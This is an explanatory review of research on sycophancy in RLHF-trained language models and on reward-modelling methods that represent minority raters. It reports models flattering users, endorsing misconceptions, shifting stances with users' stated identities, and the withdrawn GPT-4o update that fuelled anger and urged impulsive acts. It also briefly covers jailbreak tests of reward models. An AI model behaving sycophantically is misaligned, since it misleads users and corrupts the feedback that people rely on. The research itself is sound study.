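*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez, Ringer and colleagues, introduced a test that researchers still use. Each prompt starts with a user describing themselves and their views, then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language models. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. Perez and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF tended to repeat users' views, and that larger models did so more.

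A model's answer can match the user's view even if the user didn't influence it. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reused 300 of the political questions, 159 with liberal users and 141 with conservative ones. A model that always gave the liberal answer would match 53% of these users.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) moved to free-text answers and tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

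Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences could explain this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy on new pairs, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

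No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but the sharpening formula turns a 56–44 preference into 92–8 when β is 0.1. Actual training had more mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers deferred less to users' wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeated mistakes and biased feedback both increased. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed too.

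In their last experiment, users stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The endorsement usually scored below a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. These endorsements were the best of 4,096 attempts, so the percentages describe a severe test, not ordinary answers. Human raters also chose the correction less reliably on harder misconceptions, even though they were judging replies to somebody else. A persuasive false answer can therefore win a rater's approval without flattering the rater.

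### Whether raters prefer agreement when it is wrong

The answer that agrees with the user is often the better one, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, raters chose the answer that endorsed the claim more strongly than the other. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people ask a question and vote between two models' answers.

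| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits Community Alignment well and HH partly, but it does not fit Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, as in the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, but the datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions. The Meta team did not train models on the data, so they could not measure how much these preferences would grow in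 training.

Replacing raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained copies of a small Llama model on each rubric and on its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in models trained on the rubrics and 36.9% in those trained on the opposites. The team had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Among 20 qualities picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

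### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI published no figures for each change's effect, so the episode supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from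 the clicks.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. But users' approval was also part of the reward, so the trial was a poor way to detect that the model had learned to win approval in the wrong way. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

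### Telling sycophancy from adaptation

A model can give different users different answers without being sycophantic. When a user asks for help with a speech on compulsory voting, for example, it should argue for the side the user supports. A good model also adapts its vocabulary, examples and level of detail to the user.

Researchers can test whether a user's view affects a model's stance by reversing the view and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often a model agreed with users who took opposite sides on various topics.

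| Topic | Agreement with one view | Agreement with the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100% | 95% |
| Sugar | 90% | 74% |
| Remote work | 100% | 10% |
| Vegetarianism | 85% | 0% |
| Shape of the Earth | 0% | 100% |

The model has a fairly fixed stance on remote work but agrees with almost anyone about pets. This difference appears when researchers also test the opposite view. If they tested only the first view, the model would seem equally compliant on both topics.

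Whether that matters depends on the question. Agreeing with a cat lover and then with a dog lover doesn't mislead anyone, since each is describing their own taste. But the study classes the question about sugar as factual, so at least one of the views the model usually agreed with must be wrong. A user's evidence can justify changing the answer to a factual question, but their opinion alone can't.

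Compulsory voting is a harder case, because a model that tells supporters it is a good idea and opponents that it is a bad one might say nothing false to either. But both would probably think they had received an independent opinion. It helps to ask whether users would still want the answer if they knew how the model had arrived at it. Someone who requested a speech in favour would, but someone who wanted a candid second opinion probably wouldn't after learning that the model tells people on the other side the opposite.

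Developers can't observe what people would endorse on reflection, and a thumbs-up records only a first reaction. Asking users again weeks later might give a better estimate, though someone who never discovers an error in a response may stay satisfied with that response.

Suppose a campaigner for compulsory voting shows a model a speech before a televised debate and asks whether its ten claims are sound. Three are false, but the model endorses all ten. It scores perfectly on user stance matching, and the campaigner repeats the three errors on television. The opponent used the same model and also arrives with errors it endorsed. If the model had corrected the campaigner's three false claims, it would have agreed with only seven of the ten but been far more useful.

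### Newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages in which fictional people made false, disputed or unverifiable claims, and counted how often the models agreed when they should have corrected or qualified the claim. The rate ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a paragraph about the supposed writer raised the rate in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about a different person had little effect. Because the profiles and messages were synthetic, the results show that models are sensitive to such information, but they don't show how often real users get bad answers because of it.

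In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's stated opinion from that of a description of their political group. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about policy, and other models rated the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Llama 3.3 70B's comments differed by 10.3 points between users with right-leaning and left-leaning opinions, but by only 4.6 between users described as belonging to right-leaning and left-leaning groups. Comments from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, differed by 15.8 points between groups, but when users stated an opinion, they moved 5.2 points in the opposite direction. A test that used only stated opinions would miss Kimi's response to identity. Contradicting users also doesn't make a model independent of them, because its stance still depends on theirs.

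The models also left out one side's facts or arguments more often when the user gave an opinion. The share of comments with such omissions rose from 9% to 28%, or to 20% when the prompt gave only the user's political group. Language models rated the comments, and in a check on 100 of them, their scores agreed only moderately with people's.

Sycophancy also depends on how users express themselves. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 34% of 38 topics when users asked direct questions, but on 95% when they argued for a position. Newer models do not seem to be less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more points in favour of the user's side than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

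### ChatGPT's memory during the 2026 midterms

These experiments used invented users or scripted prompts. The best evidence from real accounts is *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton University team. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts.

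The extension sent ChatGPT each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. It repeated each question because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the Trump administration or local election news. Others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory.

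Turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The project found no substantial differences in tone or sources and attributes the slant mainly to what the answers emphasised.

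The average change can be small even when the answers change more for some people. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, they got one that recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. But the project chose this example to illustrate the effect, and with two answers per setting, some of the difference for any one person will be due to chance.

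The project calls its analysis preliminary and says the numbers may change. Its participants were people willing to install an extension, and they asked the researchers' questions instead of their own. Language models judged the slant, so the result depends on how well they recognise it. The comparison may understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The audit did not test whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

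It also can't show how much of the slant was sycophancy. ChatGPT may have inferred a participant's party and leaned towards it, or it may have remembered that the participant worried about hospital closures and written more about health policy, which many users would welcome. Moving towards the user's party doesn't always make an answer less balanced. For a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was the price of prescription drugs, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0, which favours neither party.

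## Reward models that represent more than one group

Suppose 90 of 100 raters favour compulsory voting and 10 oppose it. With an ordinary reward model and β at 0.1, RLHF would almost completely remove the opposing argument from a model that started out equally likely to argue either side. Several methods try to prevent this by having the reward model predict more than a single score shared by all raters.

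### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda theorem for RLHF, also proposed an alternative called distributional preference learning. It uses ordinary preference pairs and needs no information about the raters. For each answer, the reward model outputs a distribution of scores, which is meant to show how much people's views of that answer vary. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance of choosing A over B is

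P(A chosen over B) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²])

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability much as the logistic function does. The other version assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

The model can't infer the spread from a single pair of answers, because a 90–10 split fits a difference in means of 1.28 with a combined standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a difference of 12.8 with a standard deviation of 10. It also needs comparisons with other answers. Suppose the 10 opponents prefer even a badly written argument against compulsory voting to a good one for it, while all 100 raters prefer the good argument against it to the bad one. A wide spread for the argument in favour would explain this pattern.

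The team tested the method on the HH dataset, which has separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves and how much came from factors not included in the model's data. When the team combined the two sets of judgments, the method detected that the raters were following different standards. The answers accounted for only 53% of the variation, compared with 89% in a model trained on helpfulness alone and 77% in one trained on harmlessness alone.

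Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers that some judgments would strongly reject. In their jailbreak tests, the ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. With the new scoring, this fell to 20.3% for the model that used bell curves and 13.4% for the one that used a fixed set of scores, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. Without this scoring, both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary one, at 30.5% and 32.1%.

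These experiments involved two sets of instructions, and groups of people with different opinions may be harder to detect. A wide spread can also come from careless raters. The formula treats the scores of A and B as independent, although one person judges both, so the model can't show that the people who dislike A are the ones who like B. It can identify a contested answer, but not who is on each side.

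### A separate score for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives each group its own reward model. The method requires a record of which choices came from the same person, but not that person's age, religion or politics. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that makes their choices most probable. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. To train the language model, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

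The team used GPT-4 to simulate raters in two groups with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The clustering method sorted 60 simulated raters into the correct groups within four rounds.

GPT-4 again acted as the judge, comparing the finished language models with their starting version on 50 prompts. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, models trained with a single reward model won 45% to 46% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while those trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60%. However, the MaxMin reward models seem to have been trained on groups of equal size. When the single reward model was also trained on equal groups, the resulting language models won 52% to 54%, so much of MaxMin-RLHF's advantage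 may come from the balanced data. On two of the three datasets, the remaining difference is one or two prompts.

Developers also have to choose a common zero and scale for the groups' rewards, which preference pairs can't determine. Suppose supporters of compulsory voting score answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and opponents do the reverse. Ignoring the KL penalty, the model that maximizes the worse-off group's expected reward gives each answer half of the time. Adding 1 to both of the opponents' scores changes none of their predicted choices, because those depend only on the difference between scores. But supporters are now never better off than opponents, so the best model gives A every time.

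Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, identified a weakness in MaxMin-RLHF that matters most for small groups. The method trains each group's reward model only on that group's judgments, and the bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judgments. For a group that supplies 10% of the data, the bound is about three times as large as it would be for a model trained on the full dataset. Their alternative builds every group's reward from a shared set of traits. The model learns the traits from all raters' choices, and learns how much weight each group gives them from that group's own choices.

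They tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics, using formulas to simulate the groups. For reviews, the majority wanted short ones and the minority wanted positive ones that were also fairly short. For mathematics, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed reasoning. The table shows how well the finished models satisfied the minority. A model trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

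| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With a 10% minority, the shared traits helped on both tasks. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%. It also did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% minority. The amount of data can't explain this, so chance differences between training runs may be large.

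Mukherjee and colleagues designed their groups to share a preference. Supporters and opponents of compulsory voting probably both like clear and accurate answers, and a model could learn that from all 100 raters. But it would still have to learn what opponents want on compulsory voting itself mostly from the 10 opponents.

### Conditioning on a named community

The methods so far produce one language model that gives everyone the same answers. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a model to vary its answers by Reddit community. They collected about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits on politics, gender, finance, science and history. They counted a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it received at least twice as many upvotes, since earlier comments have more time to collect them. They put the subreddit's name in front of each question, then trained Llama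 2 7B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those of a model trained without subreddit names in 55% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the subject. The model trained with the names also used them as intended. When the team gave it the name of a random subreddit from the same subject area, its political answers won only 41% of comparisons with answers written for the correct subreddit.

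People judged answers for eight of the subreddits and favoured the community-specific model by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest tied. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, though this is based on 29 questions. Most of the judges were not regular members of these subreddits. The judges predicted which answer would get more upvotes, and agreed with each other only modestly.

The names did little to improve predictions of upvotes. In a separate test with reward models, they raised accuracy on political comments from 63.4% to 64.2%. The question often already indicates which community is asking, and Kumar and colleagues found that the names helped less in those cases.

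Reddit publishes only total votes, so the method treats each community as if its members agreed. A conservative who supports gun control would get the answer that most of r/Conservative prefers. The researchers also warn that a model tailored to communities could reinforce echo chambers.

### Learning from written opinions

A person's own account of their opinion is more specific than the name of a community. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) used such accounts to write statements that a group could agree on. The DeepMind team recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them into small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then drafted statements for the group from these opinions.

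The reward model in this system takes a question, one person's opinion and a draft statement, and predicts how much that person would agree with the draft. The team trained it on participants' ratings of several drafts, converted into preference pairs. The system generates 16 drafts, predicts every group member's agreement with each one, and picks the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

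Groups preferred these statements to those from Chinchilla without fine-tuning in more than 70% of comparisons. Ranking drafts with the personal reward model contributed only a small part of this. When the team used a single unranked draft from the fine-tuned model, people agreed with the statements slightly less. On the scale of the team's statistical model, ranking helped less than a third as much as fine-tuning.

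A further test showed that the statements depended on whose opinions the system had read. When the team secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

Bakker and colleagues also tried selecting the draft that would best satisfy the least satisfied member. This did not reliably change either the average agreement or the lowest. The rule for combining people's scores may matter little when all the drafts are already written to accommodate everyone.

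### The Habermas Machine

Many of the same researchers developed this work into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

1. About five participants privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
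2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla writes 16 draft group statements.
3. A smaller reward model uses each participant's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a draft.
5. The participants rank several statements selected in this way and write criticisms of the winner. The system then repeats the process using the criticisms.

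The reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, like an ordinary one, but its input also includes the opinion of the person judging. It can therefore give the same draft a high score for a supporter of compulsory voting and a low score for an opponent.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories and selects the draft with the strongest chains. Unlike Borda count, it is not affected by near-copies of a draft, which matters when one language model writes all 16. But it uses only rankings, so it doesn't capture how strongly people feel.

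A total of 5,734 people took part in the research. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's statement or a human mediator's | 439 | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| The revised statement or the first one | 1,692 | Participants preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
| Revision with or without access to the criticisms | 245 | Groups ranked statements higher when the machine had read the criticisms |
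| Reading other members' opinions, with no group statement | 372 | Agreement within groups did not change |
| A representative sample of the UK population | 200 | Agreement within groups rose, as in the main experiments |

The human mediators were ordinary participants who had received some training and could earn a bonus for winning statements, so the 56% is a modest win over amateurs, and professional mediators might do better. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the team adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

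Using the machine also changed people's opinions. The team measured agreement within a group as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about eight points in the main experiments. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge, so exposure to other views can't explain the change. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect in the rounds they won, which suggests that the effect comes from mediation itself, not from anything special about AI.

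Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Among rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority in 20% to 26%. But the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. People in the minority made up 29% of participants on average, and the team estimated that their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The criticisms seem to have given dissenters a second chance to influence the wording.

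The representative sample discussed nine questions over three weeks. On five of them, there was some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The team found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people moved. Such a link might have meant that the machine was persuading people instead of helping them find common ground.

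Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts, so a group with mistaken opinions may get a mistaken statement. Private exchanges with a machine also deprive people of the chance to build relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, a response on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, centers on that concern and argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well such tools perform.

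The system's objective is also open to question, since people may endorse a statement because it is vague, or because they think the process was fair, and still disagree about what to do. The team accepts the second possibility and argues that a statement can be useful even if it only records a disagreement that everyone recognises.

### When similar wording looks like a shared opinion

The estimates of the minority's weight depend on text embeddings, which convert each text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, showed that ordinary embeddings often give high similarity scores to texts that share wording but not opinions. In one example, a person says that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A near-copy of this statement with the opposite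 stance got a higher similarity score than a paraphrase with the same stance.

The team created 875 tests of this kind from real participants' opinions. An embedding that responded only to stance, not wording, would choose the paraphrase every time. The four they examined chose it 48%, 27%, 8% and 6% of the time. The same embeddings predicted which of two real statements a participant would prefer with 58% to 65% accuracy. This is better than chance largely because people who share an opinion often use similar words.

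Tessler and colleagues used an embedding from the Sentence-T5 family, the same family as the model that scored 48%. They reduced the problem by measuring only where a text fell on a line between "I agree" and "I disagree" statements about the question. These positions correlated at 0.64 with participants' own ratings, so the weights of 0.29 and 0.36 are reasonable but rough estimates.

Blair and colleagues improved the embeddings by training them on artificial examples in which wording and stance conflict. This raised the best embedding's accuracy on the 875 tests from 48% to 80%, but on real preferences only from 65.2% to 68.6%. GPT-4o wrote the conflicting statements for both training and testing, which may have inflated the first improvement.

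### Fitting a reward to one person

A second method from the same study did much better on real preferences. Blair and colleagues used participants' votes on a topic to learn which parts of the embedding mattered for opinions on it. They could then use the writing of people whose votes they had not used to predict those people's preferences with 77.6% accuracy. About 50 comparisons per topic, pooled across participants, were enough to beat the general training method.

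Predictions for one person can therefore rely mostly on data from others. A reward model could do the same with choices instead of writing. It could learn shared traits from everyone, as in SharedRep-RLHF, and use a few of one person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives each trait.

A simple case shows how many choices this might take. Suppose 10% of people oppose compulsory voting, and everyone picks the answer on their own side 80% of the time. The probability that a new user is an opponent starts at 10% and rises to 31% if they first choose the answer against compulsory voting. It reaches 64% after a second such choice and 88% after a third. People in the minority would get the majority's answer at first, and would have to make more choices than others before the model inferred their view.

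A person's three choices about voting would reveal little about their views on taxes or abortion. A reward model that predicts what each user likes to hear also increases the risk of sycophancy.

### What happens to a group that makes up 10% of raters

The methods would treat the 10 opponents of compulsory voting very differently. The table assumes that each method works as intended and, where the starting point matters, that the language model starts evenly split.

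| Method | What it needs to know about people | What happens to the opponents' view |
|---|---|---|
| One shared score | Nothing | It appears in 10% of answers with β at 1 and almost none with β at 0.1 |
| Distributional preference learning, bottom 1% | Nothing | The model avoids answers that the opponents strongly dislike, but may avoid their own answer too |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which choices came from the same person | It appears in about half of all answers, unless both groups prefer a compromise |
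| SharedRep-RLHF | Which group each rater belongs to | The same, with a better estimate of what the opponents want if the groups share some tastes |
| ComPO | The community of each rater and user | Opponents see it if they have their own community, and other users do not |
| Individual reward | A few choices or some writing from each user | Each opponent sees it once the model has recognised their opinion |
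| Habermas Machine | A written opinion from each participant | It can influence a joint statement if an opponent is in the group |

MaxMin-RLHF ignores group size, so a group of 1% could also get half of the answers, which seems excessive for a political opinion and worse for a false belief. One shared score with a low β gives small groups too few answers. None of the methods in the table keeps the opponents' share at 10% by design.

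ComPO and individual rewards avoid the conflict by giving people different answers. That works well for a speech or a wedding toast, but not when everyone has to share a single text, such as a public information page, or when a user wants to know what the other side thinks.

The Habermas Machine produces a shared text, but its groups are small. If organisers draw five people at random, 59% of groups will contain no opponents, and another 33% will contain exactly one. A lone opponent's opinion and criticism can still affect the wording, but four supporters who agree will always win the vote on the drafts.

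### Whether group labels predict opinions

The comparison assumes that developers can identify the 10%. They often know only a rater's age, nationality or religion, which can be a poor guide to what that person thinks. Suppose 60% of people under 35 oppose compulsory voting. A model that gives all of them the argument against it would be wrong about the other 40%. A separate reward model for young people would reproduce the original problem within the group, because the majority's ratings would outweigh the minority's.

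Wu and colleagues tried to account for such differences when predicting national survey results. They had a language model write several perspectives for each demographic group and averaged the resulting answers. Their predictions were 8% to 26% closer to the real results than those of an earlier method that used one distribution for each broad community. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the extra perspectives may not explain all of the improvement.

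Most of the methods above don't need demographic labels. MaxMin-RLHF groups people by their choices, and the Habermas Machine uses what they write. However, MaxMin-RLHF puts each rater in the same group for every question. Chakraborty and colleagues' simulated raters fitted neatly into two types, but a real person might side with one group on voting and another on taxes. Developers also have to decide how many groups to allow, and a small group may disappear if they allow too few.

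The objection is weaker when developers use group labels only to check a finished model. To find out whether a reward model agrees less often with Muslims or with people over 65, they need to know which raters belong to those groups, but they don't have to assume the members think alike.

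## Whose opinions should count, and whether matching them is alignment

Depending on the training method, the view of the 10 raters who oppose compulsory voting might appear in half of a model's answers or in almost none. Which result is better depends on why the developer consulted the raters. Their disagreement could be a mistake to correct, information about what the public thinks, or a vote that should influence the model's answers.

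### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the evidence role, their judgments give the developer a reason to believe something about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, raters help decide what the model should do. The developer then has a reason to follow their decisions even if it thinks they are wrong, much as a government accepts the decisions of an independent agency it set up.

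Suppose a country fines people who don't vote, and a user there asks how to get out of paying the fine. The model lists the excuses that officials usually accept. Of 100 raters, 60 call this answer harmless and 40 call it harmful. The table applies Coyne's account to this case.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check their judgments | What to do with the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to judge as the developer would | Compare them with the developer's own answers | Treat it as error, and overrule either side if need be |
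| Evidence about a fact | People who know about elections and fines | See whether informed raters agree | Usually follow the majority |
| Evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement with the developer or with each other | Record that 40% find the answer harmful |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | The same | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

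The question raters answer should differ too. "Which answer best fits company policy?" suggests extension, "Would most people here find this harmful?" suggests evidence, and "Should the system be able to give this answer?" suggests authority. The same person could reasonably favor an answer under one question and reject it under another.

Following the majority makes most sense when the question has a factual answer. Suppose the question is whether such answers reduce turnout, and each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time, so a model that nearly always follows it is using the evidence well. RLHF can also turn a 60–40 split into 98% for one side when people simply disagree, but the result then describes the community poorly. Even for factual questions, the calculation fails if all the raters relied on the same mistaken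 news story.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly extension, because OpenAI selected contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. Anthropic's early work on helpfulness and harmlessness comes closer to the evidence role, because Anthropic let its raters interpret both words as they saw fit and did not filter raters by how often they agreed.

Many projects mix the roles without saying so. OpenAI told its contractors to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne notes that it did not specify whose idea of harm to use. One contractor might have applied company policy, while another followed their own conscience or guessed what most people would think. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree. If so, some of the disagreement in preference data comes from raters interpreting the task differently, and would occur even if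 their opinions were identical.

A developer that selects raters for agreeing with it can't also claim that they represent the public. Coyne warns that a company making both claims could appear to share responsibility for harmful answers while keeping control over the answers. Raters' opinions can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random.

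Coyne recommends different roles for different qualities: extension for style, evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies. Coyne's example of a controversy is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but argues that the decision to refuse still needs democratic input. A representative panel could then stop a model from stating a well-established fact, which seems a lot to give up for legitimacy. The recommendation is easier to accept for compulsory voting, where there is no correct stance for a panel to suppress. Coyne leaves open how a developer should weigh the qualities when they conflict.

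### Published principles

Developers increasingly write down how they want their models to behave, and these documents can determine whether a model takes a stance at all. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and businesses and users direct the models within them. Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, under which Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer an opinion.

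Published principles are attractive because anyone can read them and check whether the model follows them, which isn't possible with a reward model's parameters or the private opinions of 40 contractors. It is also clear who is responsible when the principles are bad. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework that helps people understand and shape AI. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, at least in matters of style.

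But a small group of employees still chooses the principles, and readers can only object afterwards. General principles also leave hard cases open. OpenAI has acknowledged that a line in an earlier Spec about fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could be read in several ways that would rank the same answers differently. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases.

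The latest revision may make this harder. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The more a developer relies on a model's judgment, the less a reader can predict from the text. OpenAI also said that its current models do not yet fully meet the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters.

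### Asking a representative public

If the objection is that a few employees decide for everyone, the natural remedy is to ask everyone, or a random sample. Coyne notes that some philosophers would choose political representatives by lot, and their arguments also support giving a random panel some say over a model.

A panel needs a population to represent, however, and a model used worldwide has no obvious one. On compulsory voting, for example, a panel of Australians, who already have it, might well decide differently from a panel of Americans. Majority rule is also easiest to defend when people who lose one vote can expect to win others. A minority that loses on every question gets little from being consulted.

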